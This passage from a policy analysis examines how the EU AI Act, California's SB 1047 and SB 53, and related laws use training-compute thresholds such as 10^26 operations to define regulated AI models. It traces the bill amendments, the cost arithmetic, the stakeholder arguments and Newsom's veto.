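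The power to request information matters for classification because the threshold depends on figures that providers calculate themselves. The AI Office can ask for the number of chips, the length of the training run, the parameter count and the amount of data, and check whether the two ways of estimating compute agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a false report. Smaller discrepancies are weak evidence, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that falsified all its figures consistently would pass the check. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

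Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Many of those above 10^25 belong to the earlier generations that Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts a rebuttal before then, providers that still offer these models will have to meet the full systemic-risk duties, even though the models are no longer close to the frontier.

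## SB 1047's findings and its changing definition of a covered model

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, three months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, the last dated September 3. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in every version. Early versions used it to describe a level of capability, but the version that reached Governor Newsom combined it with a minimum cost and required a state agency to update it every year from 2027.

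### Findings that give no reason for counting compute

The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), opens with four findings that the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed, repeats word for word. Finding (a) describes California as the world leader in AI. Finding (b) lists benefits such as advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting. Finding (c) is a warning that "future development in artificial intelligence", without proper human control, could help create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Finding (d) gives the state a role in avoiding the most severe risks and in making AI innovation and "access to compute" available to academic researchers and startups.

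None of the findings claims that models trained with more compute are more capable or more dangerous. Compute appears only in finding (d), as a resource that large companies have and others need. This was the reason for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. Finding (c) is consistent with a threshold set above all existing models, because it places the danger in the future, but it doesn't identify what would make a future model dangerous. A court reading the findings to determine the law's purpose would have learned that the Legislature feared new weapons, but not why it used the number of training operations to define a covered model.

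In Section 8 of the enrolled bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Legislature justified one specific provision, the limit on public access to unredacted safety protocols and audit reports. It found that these documents may contain trade secrets or dangerous information. California's constitution requires such a finding when a law limits public access to government records. The Legislature made no such finding for the compute threshold, which didn't require one.

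Any assumption about compute and capability is therefore in the definition of a "covered model", which changed as follows.

| Version | Covered models | Fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected performance on benchmarks | Derivatives, however much compute the fine-tuning used |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Same |
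| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | No longer derivatives above 25% of the original model's compute |
| Late June | Same | Covered models in their own right from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, enrolled | Same | Same, if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |

The drafters evidently took 10^26 from Executive Order 14110. The bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", as the order did, and defines a computing cluster by the same speed of 10^20 operations per second. It doesn't include the order's lower threshold for biological models, even though biological weapons were among the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

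### Measuring later models against 2024

The February definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. Another clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so that a developer could not have escaped the law through one bad score.

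In March, Wiener split the definition into a compute test and a performance test. The performance test applied to a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The words "in 2024" also remained in the compute test, where they would have excluded every model trained from 2025 on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explains in a footnote that this was a drafting mistake. The California Legislature's April 8 text corrects it, and the definition then stayed the same until June.

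The performance test applied scaling-law reasoning more completely than any other provision in the three legal texts. Because training methods improve, the capability that a given number of operations produces depends on the date, and the test specified one. It also specified that models be compared on benchmarks of general performance. Because the bill's duties began before training, the test required a forecast of the model's performance.

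Because the test compared later models with those of 2024, it allowed for rising algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys. Suppose a developer's methods are A times as efficient as those of 2024. The compute needed for coverage is then

10^26 ÷ A.

If efficiency doubles every year, a model trained in 2025 is covered at 5 × 10^25 operations, one trained in 2026 at 2.5 × 10^25, and one trained in 2028 at about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The threshold would have fallen even though the bill lacked the formula that *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested, because each developer would have had to account for its own methods. Executive Order 14110 made no allowance for more efficient methods, and the AI Act leaves the adjustment to the Commission.

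The test still relied on forecasting benchmark scores from compute, which is less reliable than forecasting loss. It also required comparing a planned model with one that didn't exist. Even in August 2024, no available model reached the bill's threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). A developer would have had to estimate both its own untrained model's score and the score of a hypothetical 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The bill didn't specify any benchmarks or scores, or whose 2024 methods to assume, so two honest developers could have reached opposite conclusions about the same planned model.

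### The exemption for weak models

The early versions also let developers exempt a covered model from most of the bill's duties. Under the February bill, a developer could do this by making a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. In the April 16 text, the California Legislature renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional for developers to assess whether they qualified.

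A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing benchmarks. The planned model had to be weaker than a model outside the definition that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or weaker than another model that already had an exemption. This extended the bill's reasoning from capability to risk by assuming that a model weaker than a harmless one is also harmless. A developer that couldn't make the comparison could test the finished model instead.

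The comparison with models outside the definition could have helped only in unusual cases. The performance test covered capable models that the compute count would miss. By definition, such a model would be at least as good as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and therefore better than any model outside the definition, so it could hardly qualify for the exemption by being weaker than one of them. The comparison was useful only for exempting a model that the compute count wrongly included because it used more than 10^26 operations but still performed poorly, perhaps because it was narrow or badly trained.

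That made the exemption similar to the AI Act's rebuttable presumption, under which a provider can also rely on forecast benchmark results. But an EU provider has to persuade the Commission, while a developer under SB 1047 could decide for itself that its model qualified, as long as it certified the reasons under penalty of perjury.

Wiener dropped the performance test on June 5, and amendments from an Assembly committee removed the exemption by the end of June. The bill then covered any AI model above its compute and cost thresholds, even one that could only forecast the weather. The AI Act's threshold, by contrast, applies only to general-purpose models.

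### What the June amendment lost and gained

The June 5 text from the California Legislature deletes the performance test and adds a second condition to the compute test. The compute must also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

The June version mainly lost coverage of efficient models that fell below the compute threshold. Unlike the spring versions, it would not have covered a 2026 model that used 3 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model individually. SB 1047 gave no official that power, so after June the only way to cover the model was to lower the threshold for all developers.

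The change made it easier to know in advance which models the bill covered, because a developer can estimate the number of operations and their market price before training begins. It also made the bill less likely to apply to small companies. If efficiency doubled every year, the performance test would have covered a model trained in 2028 with about 6 × 10^24 operations. Those operations cost less than $9 million at $2 per chip-hour, a plausible price for 2024. Models as capable as the best of 2024 might also be common by 2028, in which case the state would have been overseeing many ordinary models.

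This tradeoff probably suited a law meant to cover a few leading developers, but not one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. The findings don't make clear which kind of law the Legislature wanted.

### What 10^26 operations would have cost

The cost condition depends on how much useful computation a dollar buys. At 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, an Nvidia H100 chip completes about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

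10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 71 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. That is above the $100 million floor, so the compute threshold alone decides whether the model is covered. At $1 an hour, the same run costs only about $70 million, and the model is not covered. Its developer would have to use 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, for the law to apply. At $1.40 an hour, a run at the compute threshold costs exactly $100 million.

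| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $143 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $71 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $36 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |

At the optimistic rental price Heim and Koessler used for their $70 million estimate, the cost threshold would have been stricter than the compute threshold from the start.

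If rental prices halved every two years, in line with the falling cost of computing power in AI chips, the price of an H100's worth of computing would drop from $2 to $1.40 in about a year and to 50 cents in four. The number of operations needed for a model to be covered would then double every two years. The bill also adjusted the $100 million for consumer inflation from 2026, which would have raised that number slightly further, although consumer prices have little to do with the price of computing.

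The June amendment therefore reversed how the compute needed for coverage would change over time. Under the spring definition, better algorithms would have lowered it to about 6 × 10^24 operations after four years. Under the new definition, cheaper computing would have raised it to 2.8 × 10^26, about 45 times as much, with no change in the law's wording.

A model had to meet both conditions, so neither could bring in a model that the other excluded. A blog commentary, thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, treats cost as the main condition and notes that the compute threshold could exempt some models that met the cost condition but never add any. Treating cost as the main condition is fair once prices fall below $1.40 an hour. Above that price, the compute threshold determines which models are excluded. At $2 an hour, for example, a run of 8 × 10^25 operations costs $114 million but falls short of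 10^26.

The bill used market prices instead of a developer's actual spending, so a developer couldn't have lowered its figure by using its own chips, as Google does, or by negotiating a discount. The figure covered only computing, not staff or data. An amendment in late June fixed the price at the start of training, so developers wouldn't have to recalculate as prices fell during a long run. But the bill didn't specify whether the average price should include long-term contracts, which tend to be cheaper than short rentals. For a model trained with close to 10^26 operations, that choice could decide whether it passed the $100 million threshold, since 10^26 operations cost about $107 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and $93 million at $1.30. The bill left the assessment to the developer and required only that it be reasonable.

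Cost is also a less direct measure of capability than compute is. A developer that reaches 20% of its chips' peak speed must rent twice as many chip-hours as one that reaches 40%. At $1 per chip-hour, its run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and produces a covered model, while the developer at 40% can do the same training for about $70 million and stay outside the law. The cost floor made sense as protection for companies with less money, but it was no better than the operation count at identifying dangerous models.

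The bill used the same market prices to cap some fines, so the caps would have fallen along with the price of computing. For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a training run costing $143 million, those caps would have been about $14 million and $43 million.

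### When a fine-tuned copy became a new model

Until June, a modified copy of a covered model remained a "derivative" no matter how much further training it received, and most duties stayed with the original developer. The June 5 version made an exception for copies fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original.

Later that month, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are close, at 25% and 30% of the original compute. For one trained with 10^27, the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original. The fixed number had the practical advantage that developers no longer had to give others enough information to tell whether their fine-tuning had reached the threshold. The European Commission later chose a relative rule, at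 one third.

When the law firm Orrick (2024) summarized the bill in July, the fine-tuning threshold still had no cost condition. Wiener added a $10 million condition in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presents this condition as permanent protection for people who work with open-source models.

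The $10 million floor would have made no immediate difference. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $43 million at $2 an hour, and would cost less than $10 million only if the hourly price fell below 47 cents. The floor mattered because a state agency could later lower the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could not have imposed a developer's duties on anyone who fine-tuned a model with fewer operations than that.

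The August amendment also seems to have introduced a mistake. The enrolled bill's definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its safeguards is not a covered model, and it is a derivative only if it is combined with other software. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. The clause was also hard to read, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech describes fine-tuned derivatives as copies that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, although the bill set that figure as the maximum.

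### Annual updates from 2027

The June 5 version had no mechanism for changing the threshold. It required a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance by July 2026 on whether a model was covered, but guidance couldn't change the number in the law. The Assembly committee's amendments replaced the guidance with a power to make binding regulations. In August, Wiener dropped the planned division and gave the power to the state's Government Operations Agency, which already existed.

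The bill required the agency to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, to update the compute thresholds for both training and fine-tuning. The regulations would have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have included experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity as well as members from industry and the open-source community. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The AI Act requires the Commission to act only "when necessary", so California's duty would have been much harder to put off.

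The regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The agency also had to take into account:

- the compute used to train covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
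- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The list comes closer than anything else in the enrolled bill to linking compute with danger. It treats the compute used for dangerous models as relevant to setting the threshold, which implies that compute is some indication of danger. The bill at least treated the strength of that link as a question for evidence, and required the agency to reassess it every year.

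But the evidence the enrolled bill called for was lopsided. The guidance that the committee replaced would have taken into account the compute of covered models with and without hazardous capabilities. The enrolled bill lists only the dangerous ones, and an agency can't tell from those alone how well a threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The first item on the list is also limited to covered models, so it would have left out a dangerous model below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have learned about that model from scientific literature or from the people it consulted, but the item most directly about compute and harm was more likely to support raising the threshold than lowering it.

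The goal of the updates also changed, from covering models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harms in the committee's version to covering those that posed "significant risk" in the enrolled bill. The greatest risk may come from only a few leading models, which favors raising the threshold over time. Significant risk is closer to a fixed standard, so it favors lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

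The agency could have changed only the two compute thresholds. The $100 million and $10 million cost floors were part of the definition both before and after 2027, so they would have limited how many more models the agency could cover by lowering those thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows that the committee deliberately kept the $100 million floor out of the agency's control so that it could assure smaller developers that only very expensive models would be covered. According to the analysis, the drawback was that the Legislature might have to change the figure if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous.

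The agency could therefore have raised the compute threshold as far as the evidence justified, but lowering it would have had no effect below the amount of compute that $100 million buys. At $2 an hour, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to that level could have covered more models. At $1 an hour, it is 1.4 × 10^26, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 would have changed nothing. If the agency had found in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 operations could help cause mass casualties, it could have lowered the threshold to 10^25, as in the EU. But the law still wouldn't have covered such a model, because training it would cost only about $14 million at $2 an hour.

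## What SB 1047's sponsors, opponents and governor said about compute

Senator Wiener told the committees that reviewed SB 1047 why the bill counted operations, which its findings do not explain. He started from scaling laws and ended by arguing for precaution. Opponents replied that compute was a poor guide to risk, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly for that reason.

### Wiener's case for testing above 10^26

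The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2, 2024 hearing included Wiener's explanation of the threshold. Wiener wrote that the average performance of AI models is "predictably related" to the number of operations used to train them, and that performance on any single task also tends to rise, but less predictably. He wrote that the largest models had probably used only about 10^25 operations, and that tests by developers and independent auditors suggested these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that substantially larger models might. He concluded that it was "prudent and reasonable" to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for such capabilities before deploying them.

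Scaling laws relate compute to loss. Predicting risk requires two further steps, from loss to capability and from capability to risk. Wiener linked compute directly to average performance, without the intermediate step of loss. That was a common view in 2024, though Erben and colleagues later found only a weak correlation between compute and combined performance across many tasks.

Wiener's caveat about single tasks matters more, because every capability the bill was meant to catch, such as helping to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, is a single task. A developer who knew a model's training compute might be able to forecast its average score and still not know whether it could do either of these.

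Wiener's argument was precautionary. He said that without testing it was "impossible to rule out the chance" that the next generation of models would be dangerous, but he did not claim that a model trained with 10^26 operations would be. The fact that compute does not reliably predict dangerous capabilities supports his argument, because developers would have less need to test for them if it did.

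The evidence of risk came from tests of existing models, not from scaling laws. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, quoted the evaluation group METR to the committee. METR had written that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 would be unable to replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. This concern was about capability, not training compute, and Wiener needed scaling laws only to turn it into a rule about the number of operations used in training.

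Wiener's reasoning doesn't justify a threshold of 10^26 operations in particular. It applies about as well to testing a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would also have been larger than any model tested so far. The staff noted that President Biden's executive order used the same 10^26 threshold.

Wiener's statement also made a case only for testing before release, but the bill's duties began before training. Developers had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a safety protocol, unless they could determine in advance that the model would be safe. The committee's staff expected that most developers would be unable to make that determination.

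In public, Senator Scott Wiener was much surer that the models would be powerful than that they would be dangerous. His office's February 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, states that systems at the threshold "would be substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". But in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote in May that the next generation of models "probably won't" have hazardous capabilities and that perhaps no frontier model ever will. The two positions are compatible, because a small chance of mass casualties can justify a test, but they mean that Wiener relied on compute only to identify powerful models and on tests to determine whether those models were dangerous.

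### "Equating model size to risk"

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. According to the same California Legislature analysis, the coalition said there was little certainty about what the definition of a covered model meant in practice, and predicted that the definition's thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected that "by equating model size to risk" the definition was both too broad and too narrow. It argued that smaller or less capable models could present much greater risks than large and capable ones.

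The charge was exaggerated for models above the threshold, because the bill still let developers avoid most duties if they could show that a large model was safe. The coalition had a point about models below the threshold. A specialized model for designing pathogens could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot, and SB 1047 left out the separate, lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Small models can help with fraud, but the coalition gave no example of one that could cause the harms the bill addressed, which were mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

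The coalition also urged California to follow federal policy and cited Biden's order, which it described as covering foundation models that pose a serious risk. It didn't mention that the order's reporting duties applied above 10^26 operations, the same threshold the coalition was attacking in SB 1047.

The committee's staff agreed that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". They asked who would decide which benchmarks counted under the performance test, which compared later models with those of 2024. Wiener promised to clarify the definition. On obsolescence, the staff presented the performance test as the bill's way of keeping up with more efficient training. They did not answer the claim that size is a poor measure of risk.

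Wiener deleted the performance test in June, which made the definition clearer but strengthened the coalition's other two objections, that the thresholds would soon be obsolete and that they did not cover dangerous smaller models.

### Doubts in the Assembly

The Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill on June 18. In their analysis, committee staff questioned whether the threshold was too low or too high. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm such as mass casualties. But they wrote that as training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to, in which case the threshold would be too high. They pointed out that the EU had set its own threshold at 10^25.

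Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The staff imagined that in five years there might be models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations, and that testing the smaller ones would make no sense. This scenario was only slightly ahead of the trend, since fourfold annual growth in training compute would take the largest models from 10^25 operations in 2024 to about 10^28 in 2029.

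However, a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after larger and better models appear, unless defenses have improved. The staff's other reason for raising the threshold was to avoid overwhelming the planned Frontier Model Division.

The staff considered the fine-tuning threshold a more serious problem. The original developer had to guarantee the safety of any copy that someone else fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, and the staff doubted this was possible. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

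Converting these figures into operations makes the mismatch clearer. For a model trained on 13 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens takes

10^26 × (2 × 10^5) ÷ (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 operations.

That is about one twenty-millionth of the fine-tuning threshold, and roughly what one H100 chip can do in an hour for about $2.

A hundred examples might only teach a model to answer in a different style, which need not be dangerous, but they might also teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. The amount of computation doesn't indicate which change occurred.

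The staff answered these doubts by pointing to the power to update both thresholds by regulation from 2027. They expected evidence to emerge on how much initial compute gives a model harmful capabilities, and how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. Regulators could change the 10^26 threshold if it proved wrong, although the bill's cost floor limited how far they could usefully lower it. The power offered little help with fine-tuning, because a threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on a hundred examples would have made almost everyone who customized a covered model responsible for its safety. The update power also rested on the assumption that compute was the right thing to measure and that only the amounts were in doubt.

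The same staff took a less cautious view when they removed the exemption for models that developers judged to be safe. SB 1047, they wrote, "is predicated on the notion" that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain compute threshold, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. That claim is hard to reconcile with their warning that such models might be harmless, and it goes further than Wiener's April statement, in which he treated the threshold as the point at which to start looking for danger.

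A better argument against the exemption was that a developer could claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that this put developers in an impossible position, and the staff agreed that assessing a model that didn't exist was confusing. Wiener's caveat about single tasks supports this argument, because a forecast of average performance can't establish that a planned model will lack a particular capability.

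The June amendment made the bill rely more heavily on the compute threshold. In his May letter, Wiener had promised developers that they would be "in the clear" if testing showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities. After the amendment, the developer of a harmless model above the thresholds still needed a safety protocol and annual certification, plus outside audits from 2028.

### Too many models or too few

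The startup incubator Y Combinator argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this an understandable concern but defended the threshold as a way to spare developers from testing many models that, on "current evidence", could not cause critical harm. He reasoned that the models already on the market were all below 10^26 and that developers had tested them for highly hazardous capabilities.

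This defense rests on test results, so it doesn't need scaling laws, but it works only for models that someone has tested. A new model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and better methods would also have been exempt, and nobody would have known whether it was safe. To extend the defense to such models, Wiener had to assume that a given amount of compute would keep producing roughly the same capabilities. He offered the update power as the answer to that problem.

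The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) predicted that the bill would cover more and more startups. SecurityWeek reports that Ben Horowitz, one of its founders, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". He also thought it was a mistake to believe that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. In an August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and compared them to 1990s export controls, which restricted supercomputers slower than today's smartphones.

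The comparison is a fair warning about fixed limits on computing, but the firm's figures don't support its forecast for SB 1047. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, so none of the three counted. The firm also pointed to the many AI startups that had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's minimum cost applied to the computing for a single model. The firm correctly said that fine-tuning had no minimum cost of its own, and Wiener added one later that month.

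The firm's complaint that the update power had no "requirements or guardrails" was wrong. The committee's version set criteria for the updates and did not let regulators change the $100 million floor. The firm could reasonably have argued that the criteria were too vague to predict where regulators would set the threshold.

Other opponents expected the opposite problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) points out that because compute costs fall rapidly, a competitor could train a model six months after a regulated company and face no regulation. The bill's cost floor would have allowed this. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $110 million today costs about $93 million in six months. Both runs could exceed 10^26 operations and produce equally capable models, but the bill would have covered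 only the first.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the tests needed to carry out the bill were underdeveloped (Lofgren 2024). She did not challenge the compute threshold. If she was right, California could not have determined which models to regulate even with a perfect measure of capability.

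Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill focused on the largest models because they had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". His evidence was mostly about biology. An expert who had tested one model said that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. This evidence suggests that models were becoming more dangerous, but not that compute was the reason. It also came from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill's threshold may have been too high.

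### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he described the key question as whether to base the threshold on the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too little. He wrote that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He gave no example, but biological models are an obvious candidate. The power to update the compute threshold could not have solved this problem, because the cost floor would still have excluded cheap specialized models.

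Newsom also thought the bill covered too much because it did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism is weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A model that mostly drafts emails could also help a user plan a biological attack, and the setting in which a company deploys it won't reveal that risk. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi doubts that anyone could enforce limits on use after a developer has built a system unsafely. Newsom's point is stronger for a large but narrow model, such as a weather forecaster, which the final bill would have covered if the model met both thresholds.

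Newsom did not dispute the link between compute and capability in either criticism, and he remarked that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace". He objected to using compute and cost as a measure of risk. He could have accepted everything Wiener wrote in April about average performance and still vetoed the bill for these reasons.

Newsom also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain the phrase, but it most naturally means a study of how capabilities have developed and where they are heading, which would probably have to include training compute as one of the main things that changed. Wiener gave a rough version of such an analysis in his April statement, when he compared existing models at 10^25 operations with larger ones to come, but Newsom did not discuss it. He also called adaptability critical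 without mentioning that the bill required annual updates to its compute thresholds from 2027.

Newsom did agree with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence and science.

Senator Scott Wiener gave the sponsors' answer in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that according to Newsom the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Those criticisms are compatible, because a poor measure of risk can both miss dangerous models and include harmless ones. The industry coalition had made both objections in April.

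Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd", saying that leading AI experts had helped write it. Neither he nor the three co-sponsors repeated his scaling-law argument or defended the 10^26 threshold. The co-sponsors warned of catastrophic threats and criticized the technology industry's influence. Wiener wrote that AI was advancing very rapidly and that its risks "advance along with" it. Newsom had questioned that link, and Wiener offered no new evidence for it.

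## SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on guardrails for AI. Their report came out in June 2025, and Senator Wiener rewrote that year's bill, SB 53, to follow its advice. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a frontier model. All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations without explaining it. Compute alone triggers only light duties under these laws, and the heavier duties depend on a company's revenue.

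### The governor's report on thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill, but it has a chapter on how lawmakers should decide whom a law covers. It sorts thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent in another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain US injury logs |
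| The cost of development | Training compute | Some US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Their starting rule is that the measure should match the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups can use headcount or revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse can use how well a model performs dangerous tasks. No legislature cares about the number of operations for its own sake, so under this rule the case for compute has to be practical.

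Bommasani and colleagues list three practical considerations: how early a quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute is known early and is easy to measure, whereas the number of users is known only after release. They think the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify a developer's compute figure.

They also list five weaknesses:

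- models that handle different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute;
- better algorithms may force very frequent updates;
- compute predicts risk poorly because it ignores how a model is distributed and adopted;
- developers are shifting compute from training a model to running it;
- distillation and synthetic data make the total hard to count.

The first, second and fourth weaken the link between training compute and capability. The third objection would apply just as much to a perfect test of capability. It also matters less for the worst harms, because one capable user may be enough to cause a catastrophe with a model that few others use.

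The paper concludes that a law should not use compute alone, and that compute works best, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply. It still considers compute possibly the most attractive of the cost measures, because amounts of money and data are hard to compare across developers. That reasoning counts against the $100 million cost floor in SB 1047, which the paper describes as the bill's threshold without mentioning the accompanying threshold of 10^26 operations.

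The alternatives have problems too. A threshold based on company size could miss a small but influential developer such as DeepSeek, and cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues find risk tests and real-world impact more promising, but nobody had settled which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold, and cite the EU AI Act as an example of flexibility because the Commission can weigh criteria besides compute.

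More than 60 people and organizations commented on the California working group's March 2025 draft report. Some considered compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to dismiss them more strongly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds acknowledged significant flaws in them. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), supported thresholds in general but warned that distillation and rising efficiency could make compute figures obsolete. Compared with the draft, the final version more sharply criticizes laws that rely only on compute.

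### Findings about capability, with no mention of compute

The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with 16 findings, four times as many as SB 1047. None of them mentions compute, so none links it to capability.

Five of the findings repeat principles from the governor's report almost word for word. They cover balancing benefits and risks, building a base of evidence, transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The report has eight principles, and one of those the Legislature left out advises lawmakers to state clearly what they want to achieve and to choose thresholds that fit those goals.

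In its findings, the Legislature asserted only the last step in the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk. In finding (j), it expresses concern that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In finding (o), it cites the report and legislative testimony as evidence of "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk".

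The Legislature comes closest to explaining the threshold in finding (k), which calls for legislation that tracks "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A high compute threshold suits that aim as long as the leading developers use the most compute. Like SB 1047, SB 53 leaves out models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, an omission Newsom had objected to when he vetoed the earlier bill. In finding (n), however, the Legislature acknowledges that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

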